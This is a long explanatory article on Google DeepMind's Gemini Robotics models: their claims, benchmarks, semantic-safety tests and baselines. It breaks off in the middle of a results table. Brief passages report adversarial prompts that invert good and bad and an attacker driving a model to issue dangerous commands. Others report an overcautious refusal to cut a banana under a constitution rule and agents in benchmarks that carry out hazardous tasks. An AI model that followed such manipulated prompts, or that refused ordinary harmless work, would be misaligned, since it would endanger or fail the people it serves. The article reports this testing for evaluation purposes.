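# The launch of Gemini Robotics and Gemini Robotics-ER in March 2025

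## What Google DeepMind released and claimed in March 2025

On 12 March 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced two AI models for robots, Gemini Robotics and Gemini Robotics-ER. It built both on Gemini 2.0, the general-purpose model that Google had introduced a few months earlier. In the announcement, *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, the laboratory's head of robotics, Parada (2025), presented the pair as the foundation for "a new generation of helpful robots".

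Gemini Robotics takes camera images and a text instruction, such as "fold the dress", and outputs robot movements. It predicts these movements in action chunks, short series that the robot carries out in order. Gemini Robotics-ER also takes images and text but answers in text. The answer might be the coordinates of a mug's handle, a box around every object on a table, or a program that calls the robot's existing controls.

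ER stands for embodied reasoning, the ability to locate objects and spatial relations in real scenes and use them to decide how to act. According to the Gemini Robotics Team's technical report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the developers built Gemini Robotics by training a smaller, faster version of Gemini Robotics-ER on recordings of robot movement.

### Why robots fail in new scenes

A factory arm can repeat one movement all day because the part always arrives in the same place. Robots that learn from examples are more flexible. In the usual method, imitation learning, a person operates the robot remotely through a task many times, and a model learns from these recorded demonstrations to reproduce the movements based on what the cameras saw. But if the lighting, the background or the shape of an object changes, the camera images no longer resemble those in the demonstrations, and the learned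 movements may miss. The Gemini Robotics Team called this lack of robust generalization a key bottleneck for using robots widely in homes and industry.

More demonstrations would help, but each one takes a person's time, and robot data will not soon match the amount of text and pictures already on the web. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Google DeepMind project, therefore began with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. A VLM can pick out the strawberry in a photograph and name the bowl it belongs in, but it cannot move a robot arm.

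Brohan and colleagues enabled VLMs to control robots by writing movements as text. Each movement was a row of whole numbers specifying how far the gripper should shift along and turn around each axis, how far it should open, and whether the task was finished. Every number except the finish signal had 256 possible values. They trained existing VLMs on robot demonstrations written in this form, along with web images and text to preserve what the models had already learned. The resulting models could output movements the same way they output words, and software converted the numbers back into motion. Brohan and colleagues called this kind of system a vision-language-action model (VLA).

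Across about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did about as well on familiar tasks as RT-1, a far smaller model trained on the same robot data. It did roughly twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, where the researchers had hoped for a gain. It could also follow instructions unlike any in the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3. A version that first wrote out a plan could choose a rock as an improvised hammer. A model of the same design trained from scratch, without the web knowledge, performed very poorly.

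RT-2 could recognize a heart symbol because of its training on web data, but it could not make a movement that its demonstrations lacked, such as folding a shirt. Brohan and colleagues attributed this to the narrow range of skills in their data, which came from 13 robots in an office kitchen and consisted mostly of picking up, moving and placing things and opening drawers. The model was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), issued one to three commands a second, and a version a tenth of that size issued about five.

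### The robot behind the data

Most of the movements in Gemini Robotics come from ALOHA 2, a tabletop research robot with two arms, each ending in a two-fingered gripper. Aldaco, Armstrong and colleagues designed it for recording demonstrations in bulk (*ALOHA 2*, 2024). The operator moves two smaller arms with the same joints by hand, and the larger arms copy the motion. Four cameras film the work, one from above, one from low down and one on each wrist, while software logs the joint positions 50 times a second. The operator uses foot pedals to keep or discard each recording.

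Aldaco and colleagues reported that the design made it easier to collect hundreds of demonstrations per robot per day, even for tasks like folding a T-shirt or tying a knot. They also left the far side of the table open so that a second person can stand there and take part. Their hardware designs are public, so other laboratories can build the machine. For Gemini Robotics, the developers ran a fleet of these robots for twelve months and gathered thousands of hours of demonstrations across thousands of tasks.

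### The three claims

Parada argued that a useful robot model needs to be general, interactive and dexterous. She claimed "a substantial step in performance on all three axes" but gave a number only for generality.

Generality is the ability to handle situations the model has not encountered before. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that Gemini Robotics can solve many tasks "out of the box, including tasks it has never seen before in training", and that it "more than doubles performance on a comprehensive generalization benchmark" compared with other leading VLAs. "Out of the box" means without fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data for a particular task. Out-of-the-box tasks can include tasks from training, as did the Gemini Robotics Team's dexterity test, whose 20 tasks all came from the training dataset. The team's robot tests included only one other VLA,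 its own re-implementation of a model called π0. The second baseline, or comparison model, was a diffusion policy, a type of robot controller that is not built on a large VLM.

The announcement used "interactivity" for two abilities, following instructions in everyday speech and different languages, and reacting to changes in the robot's surroundings. It said that if an object slips or someone moves it, the model "quickly replans and carries on". RT-2 issued one to three commands a second, so a robot running it would have reacted late to a slipping cup. Quick replanning was a real change from RT-2 if the claim was true. The announcement's evidence for the claim was video.

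Parada used "dexterity" to mean the kind of careful handling that people do with their fingers, such as folding origami or packing a snack into a Ziploc bag. The announcement did not mention that the technical report's results for the origami fox and the packed lunch came from versions of the model fine-tuned on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task. The team fine-tuned them because it judged such tasks to be beyond the general model. The claim of generality and the examples of dexterity therefore concern different versions of Gemini Robotics, though a reader of the announcement could easily suppose that a single model did both.

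Two of the developers were more open about this afterwards. One of them, Ted Xiao, said on the *Gemini Robotics* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the model was already very good without extra training, but that robot models often still need fine-tuning to perform reliably. He placed robotics somewhere between GPT-3, which came just before ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT's first version.

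Google DeepMind also said that Gemini Robotics had controlled two embodiments (robot bodies with their own arms, hands and cameras) besides ALOHA 2. One was a pair of Franka arms, which are common in university laboratories, and the other was Apollo, a full-size humanoid with five-fingered hands from the company Apptronik. The model needed fine-tuning on data from each new body.

Parada claimed that Gemini Robotics-ER can handle every step of controlling a robot, from perception to writing the code, and that it succeeds two to three times as often as Gemini 2.0. When code is not enough, the model can use in-context learning by following a handful of demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

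### The demonstration videos

Parada's post included a main video, "Gemini Robotics: Bringing AI to the physical world", and one video for each of the three claims. Most of the footage shows robot arms at a table.

In the best-known demonstration, meant to show generality, a person asks a pair of ALOHA arms to "slam dunk the basketball", and the robot picks up a small orange ball and pushes it through the net of a toy hoop. TechRadar's *Gemini just got physical and you should prepare for a robot revolution* also describes the main test of interactivity, in which a researcher keeps moving a bowl while the robot tries to put grapes into it, and the arm adjusts and gets them in. Engadget's *DeepMind's latest AI model can help robots fold origami* describes a similar test on the ALOHA 2 robot, in which the researcher moves a Tupperware container just after asking the robot to put fruit in it.

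To demonstrate dexterity, the robots fold paper, play tic-tac-toe on a wooden board and wipe a whiteboard. Google's video post *Take a closer look at our new Gemini models for robotics* (Esposito, 2025) also shows lunch packing and spelling words with Scrabble tiles. A separate Google DeepMind video, *Gemini Robotics*, covers the humanoid and the partnership with Apptronik.

The text Google published with these videos does not mention playback speed, editing or the number of attempts, whether in the announcement, Esposito's post or the description of the Apptronik film. The announcement mentions tasks unseen in training under generality, but does not discuss training under dexterity. Hackaday (2025) asked its readers how cherry-picked the examples were. Without a count of attempts, a video shows only that the robot managed the task at least once. The technical report does provide a count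 for the origami and lunch box tasks, with 20 trials each.

*How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025), a Google company blog post dated 1 April, describes how the slam dunk came about. In a session before the launch, Parada and the team gave an ALOHA robot tasks it had not done, with objects it had not seen. Parada put a shoe on the table and asked the robot to place some pens inside. It paused, then did so. The team then found the toy hoop and asked for a slam dunk, which the robot performed on its first try. Parada called this "a step change" and said the robot had never seen anything related to basketball.

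That last remark could be true only of the robot's demonstrations, because Gemini 2.0 learned from web-scale text and images, where slam dunks are not rare. The robot seems to have joined a concept from the web to a movement it already had, picking up a small object and putting it into an opening. Brohan and colleagues had measured the same kind of transfer in RT-2, but this robot had two arms and a far wider range of movements. The result is still impressive, since nobody had prepared the robot for the hoop. But a success rate can't be calculated from two successes that the head of the project chose to describe.

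In Meares's piece, Parada said roboticists normally train a robot on one task until it masters it. The team instead trained the model on a huge number of tasks at once and expected it to learn to generalize. Parada said helpful robots in the home were "some years away".

### Who got access, and what was published

Almost nobody outside Google could use either model at launch. Google partnered with Apptronik to build the next generation of humanoid robots on Gemini 2.0. It gave Gemini Robotics-ER to a group of "trusted testers", of which Parada named four robot makers: Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools. A shorter Google notice, *Gemini Robotics and Gemini Robotics-ER are two new Gemini models*, described both models as being in testing with partners and trusted testers. The announcement gave no price and no date for wider access.

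Google DeepMind (2026) has since widened access to the ER line by offering a successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through Google AI Studio, its web platform for developers.

In March 2025, the public got mostly documentation and test material. The announcement already cited the technical report, though the version on the preprint server arXiv dates from 25 March. Google DeepMind released ERQA with the report, an open benchmark that measures embodied reasoning with 400 multiple-choice questions about images. A typical question might be how far to turn an oven dial to match the others. Xiao said in the interview that the researchers had picked every image and written every question by hand to keep the material out of the training data.

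Google DeepMind also released the ASIMOV datasets, which test semantic safety (whether a model avoids actions whose danger depends on meaning and context, such as serving peanuts to an allergic person). The name recalls Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics had inspired the laboratory's earlier "Robot Constitution," a set of written rules for choosing safe tasks.

Google DeepMind did not release the robot demonstrations or the weights of either model, which are the numbers anyone would need to run a trained model independently. An outside laboratory could build an ALOHA 2 from the public designs and test any VLM on the ERQA questions, but it could not repeat the tests of Gemini Robotics on a real robot.

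## Gemini Robotics-ER: how it locates objects, plans movements and judges safety

Gemini Robotics-ER gives positions in a few fixed text formats that a robot's software can read. The technical report, *Gemini Robotics*, lists these formats in an appendix.

Gemini Robotics-ER gives a point as a pair of whole numbers, vertical position first, on a scale from 0 to 1000 regardless of the image's size. The point [500, 250] is halfway down the image and a quarter of the way across. On an image 1280 pixels wide and 720 high, that is y = 0.5 × 720 = 360 and x = 0.25 × 1280 = 320. Much software puts x first, and a program that assumed that order would wrongly place the point at x = 640, y = 180.

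A box around an object takes four numbers on the same scale, for its top left and bottom right corners. A grasp is a point plus an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, where 0 means the gripper's fingers line up with the horizontal axis of the image. This format covers only grasps from straight above. A 3D box takes nine numbers (three each for position, size and rotation), and the model estimates the box's real-world dimensions from a single photograph.

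Gemini 2.0 can respond to indirect requests. When asked where a person would take hold of a mug, it pointed to the handle, and when asked what could clean up a spill, it drew a box around a towel. It can also connect points into a path, such as a series of positions for wiping a tray. The developers noted that it cannot do complex motion planning, such as steering around obstacles, so a path that looks sensible in the image may still pass through an obstacle.

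### How accurately it locates things

Gemini 2.0 could already point to objects and draw boxes around them, and extra training made Gemini Robotics-ER much better at both. The developers tested pointing on three public image collections, counting a point as correct if it fell inside the target's outline. On Paco-LVIS, which tests pointing to parts of objects, Gemini Robotics-ER scored 71.3%, against 46.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On Pixmo-Point, which uses web images, it scored 49.5%, against 25.8% for Flash.

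Where2Place tests how well models find free space in indoor scenes, which a robot needs to do whenever it puts something down. Gemini Robotics-ER scored 45.0%, above Flash's 33.8% but below the 63.8% reached by the largest version of Molmo, a model specialized for pointing.

The developers used SUN-RGBD, a standard collection of indoor scenes, to test how well models draw 3D boxes around objects. They measured average precision, which rewards finding the objects and penalizes false detections. Gemini Robotics-ER scored 48.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 30.7. ImVoxelNet, the best of three specialized systems, scored 43.7 on an easier version with only 10 categories of object. Gemini Robotics-ER's score is strong for a general model, which can also look for objects outside any fixed list.

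ERQA tests reasoning rather than pointing accuracy. Its questions cover, for example, where a movement will lead, what state an object is in and which action comes next. About 28% of them use more than one image, and these tend to be harder.

| Model, February 2025 | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 48.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 50.5% |
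| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.5% | 45.8% |

These scores are for the base Gemini 2.0 models and their rivals. The developers published no ERQA score for Gemini Robotics-ER, so the effect of its extra training on this benchmark is unknown. With 400 questions, chance can easily shift a score by two or three points, and Gemini's lead over GPT-4o on direct answers was smaller than that. The evidence that reasoning step by step helps is more convincing because all five models improved.

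Newer models do considerably better on ERQA. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a harder test, *ERQA+*, along with scores on the original questions. On the original ERQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.0% and GPT-5 scored 59.3%. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, scored 45.8%, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash when answering directly. Scores differed more on the harder questions, with 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 45.0% for GPT-5 and 19.3% for GPT-5 Nano. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reported that the latest ER model had the highest ERQA accuracy of the models it compared.

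### Controlling a robot by writing code

A model that can locate a banana and write a program can, in principle, direct a robot to pick the banana up. The developers tested this on the ALOHA 2 robot by giving the model a list of commands to use in its programs. Some commands move a gripper, open or close it, or read the robot's state. Others find an object or work out a grasp. For these, the same Gemini model examines the camera image and supplies the coordinates, so the robot needs no separate vision system.

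The developers say this kind of control requires no training on robot movements. But their model card gives a single list of training data for Gemini Robotics-ER and Gemini Robotics, which includes robot sensor and action data, so it is unclear whether the ER model was trained on any of it.

One task was to put a banana in a bowl. The table was 80 centimetres wide with an arm at each end, and the arms' reach overlapped only in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle. If the arm that picked up the banana could not reach the bowl, it had to pass the banana to the other arm. The developers published three samples of the model's output on such a task, apparently from separate attempts.

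The first is a plan the model wrote after receiving an overhead image and the instruction. The robot would open both grippers, pick up the banana with the right arm and put it down where the left arm could reach it. It would then move the right arm out of the way, pick up the banana with the left arm and release it over the bowl.

Another sample contains the code for grasping a banana. The program requests a grasp position and receives a point 21 centimetres left of the table's centre and 4 centimetres from the midline. It moves the left gripper there and closes it. The robot's state then shows that the fingers are 0.94 centimetres apart. They would have met if the gripper had missed, so the model concludes that the grasp worked and raises the banana to 10 centimetres above the table.

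In the remaining sample, the gap between the gripper's fingers is zero after they close. The model writes that the grasp has failed and that it will move the gripper slightly above the banana and try again. After some steps that the developers left out, the fingers close with a gap of 4 centimetres, and the model judges the grasp successful.

The check is simple and useful, although a gap between the fingers can't confirm that the gripper has picked up the right object. The developers came up with the check. The model worked zero-shot, meaning without demonstrations, but they gave it a good deal of guidance in the prompt. They explained the finger distance, instructed the model to compare the result of every step with its goal, and mentioned that a gripper may need reopening after a failed grasp. In the instruction for the banana, they also described how to pass it between the arms by laying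 it on the table.

### Learning from ten demonstrations

Code works poorly for movements that are hard to describe as a few gripper positions, such as folding cloth. For these, the developers used in-context learning. They recorded a person operating the robot through the task ten times and converted each recording into text that listed where the objects were and how the grippers moved. They added a description of each action in words and put all of this in the prompt with the current scene. The model then wrote a new series of gripper positions instead of code.

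The method builds on earlier work by Norman Di Palo and Edward Johns, who needed separate vision models to find the objects, whereas Gemini Robotics-ER finds them itself. The descriptions in words helped it choose the right arm and where to touch an object.

The developers compared both methods on seven simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each and the objects in random positions.

| Simulated task | Flash, zero-shot | ER, zero-shot | Flash, 10 demonstrations | ER, 10 demonstrations |
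|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 34% | 86% | 94% | 96% |
| Put a banana in a bowl | 54% | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 46% | 72% | 36% | 74% |
| Put a bowl on a rack | 24% | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Pass a banana between arms | 26% | 54% | 94% | 96% |
| Put three fruits in a bowl | 4% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| Pack a toy and close the box | 0% | 0% | 26% | 54% |
| Average | 27% | 53% | 51% | 65% |

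Google DeepMind claimed in the launch announcement that Gemini Robotics-ER had two to three times the success rate of Gemini 2.0. In simulation, without demonstrations in the prompt, its average success rate was just under twice as high, which the developers described as "almost 2x" in the technical report. Some tasks were within the advertised range, such as lifting a banana, where Gemini Robotics-ER succeeded 2.5 times as often. With demonstrations, its average was only about 1.3 times that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

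Demonstrations helped Gemini Robotics-ER most when the two arms had to work together. The demonstrations made it worse at putting a bowl on a rack and at collecting three fruits, and the developers did not explain why.

The developers tested only Gemini Robotics-ER on a real ALOHA 2, so there is no real-world comparison with Gemini 2.0. Gemini Robotics-ER's average success rate was 25% zero-shot and 65% with ten demonstrations. The demonstrations raised the rate from 30% to 70% for passing the banana between arms, from 44% to 67% for wiping, and from 0% to 56% for folding a dress that already lay flat on the table. Wiping counted as a success once the sponge had covered the whole stain, whether or not the stain came off. Each task had only nine or ten trials, and the 56% for the dress represents five successful folds in nine trials.

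The developers blamed the zero-shot failures at folding mainly on imprecise grasps, and the lower real-world score for passing the banana on imperfect calibration and other noise. Folding five dresses after ten demonstrations is remarkable for a model that answers in text, but it isn't good enough for practical use. The developers turned to Gemini Robotics for dexterous work.

### Judging whether an instruction is safe

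Traditional robot safety covers collisions, work-area limits and contact force. Neither Gemini model handles these. The developers wrote that models like Gemini Robotics need separate low-level controllers to enforce such limits, depending on the robot and its surroundings. Those controllers can stop an arm from pressing too hard, but semantic safety also requires a model that understands the scene.

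A model can also express a prejudice by where it points, so the developers trained Gemini 2.0 and Gemini Robotics-ER to decline requests that require a generalization the image does not support. The rejection rate for such requests rose from 20% to 96%.

To test semantic safety in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) needed pictures of situations too dangerous to stage. They started from ordinary video frames of homes and offices. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to suggest a change that would make the scene more hazardous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator to make the change. Gemini then generated several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each context. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for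 a robot butler clearing the dining table. People voted on the final labels.

Many of these instructions sounded dangerous or harmless even without the picture, so the researchers also took their own photographs. A model can judge an instruction such as "Place finger under this" only by looking at the image.

Another set of questions came from injury records. About 100 American hospitals report emergency cases to a national database, often in a single line, for example that a man stepped on a nail. Gemini turned the 2023 records into first-person situations. In one, a 51-year-old man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the model has to judge an instruction to skip the guard. To make questions harder, the researchers had a language model add a detail that should reverse the answer. They also included ethical dilemmas, some drawn from science fiction.

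The ASIMOV collection has almost three million instructions, but nearly all are training data without human labels. The test set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them.

#### Written constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues also used the dangerous scenes to generate new robot constitutions. For each scene, Gemini wrote a rule that would have prevented the harm, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software then went through thousands of these rules and kept each one only if the list did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

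A language model could then amend the rules by inventing a case where one of them failed and rewriting the rule to cover it. Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids injuring a human being, which would rule out surgery, so the amended law refers to minimizing harm. Using a constitution takes no training, because the text goes at the start of the prompt and the model then judges whether an instruction violates it.

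The score is the share of judgments that match the human labels. Without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% across the collection. The constitution with the best overall result raised this to 87.7%, but at about 300,000 characters it was far too long to read for every decision. A short constitution based on the idea of a good person scored 88.8%.

The long constitution was mainly useful when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. The model then scored 80.9% with the constitution and 33.6% without it. The comparison is biased in the constitution's favour, because a model without one is following its prompt when it gets such a question wrong. Still, specific rules leave less to the judgment of a model that someone has tampered with.

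Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live test over a video call, the model did not approve cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule protecting fragile items.

*Gemini Robotics* contains similar tests of the 2025 models. Gemini Robotics-ER had extra training on such questions but did about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash on both images and injury scenarios. The developers found that the training and constitutions did help against the prompt that reversed good and bad.

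### Judging an action and acting safely

In all of these tests the model judged a written description of an action. No robot had to notice a hazard while doing another task, or stop partway through a movement. Sermanet and colleagues proposed a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body. They did not build the complete system, but they tested the checking step on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already got the model to issue a dangerous command. When it reasoned step by step and its prompt warned about trickery, a second copy of the model caught all seven commands, even without a constitution.

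Other researchers have since found a wide gap between recognizing danger and avoiding it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, describes a benchmark that gave nine agents hazardous household tasks in a simulator. The most cautious agent, running on GPT-4, refused 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. Another refused 7% and caused the dangerous outcome in 51%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might refuse more often.

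Weak perception explains only part of the gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models with strong perception almost never refused a hazardous instruction. In a case from *When the World Is the Test Suite*, an agent discussed the obstacles in its way in its written reasoning but produced a plan that ignored them. Agents that reliably approved valid actions when given all the evidence did far worse on the same cases when they had to gather the evidence and act on it. A high ASIMOV score is therefore an encouraging sign of what a model knows, but only weak evidence of how a robot would behave.

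### ER 2 and ASIMOV-Agentic

Later ER models directed more of what the robot does. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, released in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), plans a task and passes instructions for each step to a VLA, which carries them out. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that this combined system also reasons explicitly about safety violations. *ASIMOV Benchmark v2* describes a second version of ASIMOV, which added videos of scenes turning from safe to unsafe and tested whether models would trigger an intervention.

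Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 followed in April 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that it succeeded more often than ER 1.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on four kinds of task, including reading instruments such as gauges.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, released on 30 July 2026, can follow live video and plan the next step while the robot is still moving. It can call a vision-language-action (VLA) model or a robot's own navigation software as a tool, and it can coordinate several robots. Hansen and Xu tested how well it can track progress through a task by dividing the task into five stages. It identified the right stage 57.4% of the time, which was better than the competing models, but a robot that relied on it would often be wrong about its progress. The model was much better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds,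 though an error of that size could still make a nearly full cup overflow.

ASIMOV-Agentic came out on the same day and comes closer to testing behaviour, because the model has to supervise a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists the four abilities tested. The model should refuse tasks that break its operating rules and stop the robot if hardware fails or a person comes too close. It should also keep the VLA from attempting tasks that are impossible or unlike those it was trained on, and ask a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear.

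The original questions about whether an instruction is undesirable do not test the last two abilities. They matter because even an innocent request can cause harm if the planner passes it to a VLA that cannot carry it out. But a benchmark for the planner does not show that the robot's movements are safe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports separate simulator tests in which tabletop robot controllers completed more than 90% of their tasks but behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes.

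Hansen and Xu also reported that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) called such stopping a key requirement in safety standards for robots that work alongside people. Google DeepMind does not rely on the model alone for this. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The terms in Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibit using the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transportation.

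## Gemini Robotics: how it controls a robot and how it was tested

A large VLM such as Gemini Robotics-ER can take seconds to answer. That is tolerable when the answer is a program that then moves the arm, but too slow for guiding a gripper through a fold. The developers therefore split Gemini Robotics into a backbone that runs in the cloud and a smaller decoder that runs on the robot's own computer. They made the backbone by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Gemini Robotics-ER. According to the technical report, *Gemini Robotics*, distillation and other changes cut the response time to under 160 milliseconds.

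When a person wants the robot to close a laptop, the robot's software sends the backbone the current camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a question about what action the robot should take. The decoder turns the backbone's output into an action chunk, and the arms carry it out. About 250 milliseconds pass between the images and the chunk.

The arms make 50 movements a second, or about 12 in 250 milliseconds. If the model predicted only one movement at a time and the robot waited for each, it would make four movements a second, no faster than the smaller version of RT-2. With a chunk of 13 or more movements, the arms can keep moving until the next chunk arrives. But every movement relies on images at least a quarter of a second old, so the robot can't respond to a slipping object any sooner. The robot also needs a dependable network connection. The developers did not say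 how large the two parts are or how many movements a chunk contains.

The developers trained the model on thousands of hours of their own ALOHA 2 demonstrations, mixed with web documents, code, images, audio, video, and questions and answers about pictures and physical scenes. They did not publish the exact number of hours or the proportions of the mixture.

### The baselines and their fairness

The main baseline was π0, which the developers considered the best VLA with publicly available weights. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built it from PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters, and added a 300-million-parameter "action expert" that produces the movements. The action expert starts with random numbers in place of the next 50 movements and corrects them in ten steps. At each step it takes the current version of the chunk, A, and what the robot observes, o, and predicts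 a direction of change, v. The update is:

A ← A + 0.1 × v(A, o)

After ten updates, the noise has become a usable chunk of 50 movements, lasting one second. The other baseline, the diffusion policy, also refines noise into movements. The developers added a text encoder so that a single policy could distinguish between many tasks.

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote their own version of π0 and trained both it and the diffusion policy on the robot data used for Gemini Robotics. In each trial they ran the models one after another in random order, so that worn motors, changing light or network delays would not favour one of them. They did not say whether the people scoring the trials knew which model was running.

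Using the same data was sensible. Black and colleagues had trained the original π0 on about 10,000 hours of their own recordings from seven robot configurations, so testing that model on ALOHA 2 would partly have measured the difference between robots. But using the same data also meant that a competitor built and tuned the version of π0 in the tests.

As a check, the developers fine-tuned the public π0 on eight short tasks. The public model did about as well as their own version of π0 on five tasks and worse on the other three, so their version does not seem to be a weak copy. Still, the public model is easy to match on this robot. When Physical Intelligence released π0, it warned that the model was developed for the company's own robots, which differ from ALOHA, and might not work on others. The check can't rule out that Physical Intelligence would have trained a better model on Google's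 data.

The hardware was also unequal, since both baselines ran on a workstation with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card while Gemini Robotics ran mostly in the cloud. The developers credited much of Gemini Robotics' lead to the stronger Gemini backbone. That is plausible, but the models differ in too many ways for the tests to isolate the cause.

### Generality

The developers first picked 20 tasks from the training data, such as folding trousers and stacking measuring cups, and tested the three models on them without fine-tuning. Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of the tasks. It was the only model that ever opened a pink folder, inserted a red block or wrapped a wire around headphones. Inserting a shoelace remained very hard. These are good results for a single model that had not been fine-tuned, but it had already been trained on these tasks.

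The claim that Gemini Robotics "more than doubles performance" comes from a second test, a benchmark of 85 tasks. About a fifth of them matched conditions in the training data. The others changed the look of the scene, the wording of the instruction, or the objects and their positions.

The benchmark is less varied than one might expect from the number 85. All the changes in appearance and wording apply to four basic tasks in one lunch-packing scene. The robot had to put green or red grapes into a particular compartment of a box, put a snack bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag, or unzip the bag. The developers added unfamiliar objects, covered the wooden table with a blue and white cloth, or changed the lighting. They also rephrased the instructions, made them more descriptive, added typos, or translated them into Spanish, the only other language in the benchmark. For changes that required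 different movements, they used six tasks, including tightening bottle caps and folding dresses, in several scenes.

The table gives success rates, with progress scores in brackets.

| Condition | Gemini Robotics | π0, Google's version | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch tasks, as in training | 79% (0.88) | 8% (0.33) | 50% (0.55) |
| Lunch tasks, new look | 50% (0.75) | 8% (0.36) | 23% (0.34) |
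| Lunch tasks, new wording | 39% (0.65) | 11% (0.32) | 19% (0.34) |
| Movement tasks, as in training | 67% (0.69) | 22% (0.31) | 30% (0.32) |
| Movement tasks, new objects or positions | 53% (0.60) | 6% (0.11) | 17% (0.26) |

The results support the claim. Averaged over the three kinds of change, Gemini Robotics had a progress score of 0.67, compared with 0.26 for π0 and 0.31 for the diffusion policy. Its lead in success rates was larger.

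However, π0 completed only 8% of the lunch trials even under familiar conditions, which is too low to show much about generalization, so the diffusion policy is the more useful comparison. When the scene looked different, Gemini Robotics kept 63% of its original success rate and the diffusion policy kept 46%. With new wording, they kept 49% and 38%. Gemini Robotics was much better at the tasks to begin with and somewhat more robust when conditions changed.

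Its results also varied a lot with the type of change. It completed 43% of trials with Spanish instructions, while neither baseline completed any. With typing errors it completed only 14%, the same as the diffusion policy. Its progress score with typing errors was 0.54, so it often did part of the job. (Putting grapes in the wrong compartment, for example, earned 0.5.)

In the movement tasks, Gemini Robotics succeeded 87% of the time when objects were in new positions, but only 29% when the objects themselves were new, such as a dress in another size. Such changes remained difficult for its successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, whose lowest progress score among the five categories Google DeepMind charted was 0.54, for action generalization.

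These detailed figures are rough. The success rates for the four changes of wording were 14%, 43%, 43% and 57%, which match one, three, three and four successes out of seven. That suggests about seven trials for each change, so a single trial would shift the rate by about 14 percentage points.

#### Tasks that require reasoning

Eight further tasks more directly tested the claim that the model can solve tasks "it has never seen before in training". In one, the robot had to put a white toy mouse in the matching pile, with piles of brown and grey mice nearby. In another, it had to recognize sushi as "the Japanese fish delicacy" and put it in a lunch box. The robot data contained neither that phrase nor the word "matching". The general model's success rate averaged about 40% across the eight tasks.

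The developers then fine-tuned a variant on a relabelled version of their robot data. This variant predicts each arm's path over the next second, then converts the path into movements. Its average success rate was 73%. It sorted the mouse correctly 79% of the time, up from 29%, but its success rate at packing the smallest can of Coke rose only from 30% to 40%.

The variant needed no demonstrations of the new tasks, so the general model probably already had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when moving the arms. The eight tasks mostly involved picking up the right object and putting it in the right place. The developers' plans for future work included combining this kind of reasoning with precise handling in unfamiliar situations.

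### Interactivity

To test how well the models follow instructions, the developers used 25 commands in five scenes, some of them with unfamiliar objects. The commands were specific, such as placing a blue clip to the right of some yellow sticky notes. Gemini Robotics and π0 did better than the diffusion policy, even in simple familiar scenes, which the paper *Gemini Robotics* attributes to their stronger language encoders. Gemini Robotics did best with new objects and detailed instructions. π0 moved towards the correct object if that object was familiar from training, but it had trouble with descriptions like "top black container".

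The ranking of the baselines is odd, because π0 did far worse than the diffusion policy on the familiar lunch tasks. Perhaps π0 was better at choosing an object than at completing the task. With so few commands and basic tasks, the ranking may also depend heavily on which ones the developers chose.

The developers reported no score for the quick replanning that Parada claimed. They did not measure how often the robot recovers when a person moves its target, or how it copes when the instruction changes halfway through. A quarter-second delay makes quick corrections plausible, and the videos with the moving bowl show that the robot can make them.

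The closest thing to a measurement is a card game in which the robot had to wait for a person to play before playing its own card. The robot succeeded in 90% of trials, but it used a version of the model fine-tuned for the game.

### Dexterity

The developers fine-tuned Gemini Robotics for six long tasks, including the card game, using 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each. They fine-tuned both baselines on the same demonstrations and trained a separate diffusion policy from scratch for each task. They tested each model 20 times per task, except on the spelling game, where they tested it 12 times.

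| Success rate after specialization | Gemini Robotics | π0, Google's version | Diffusion, fine-tuned | Diffusion, single task |
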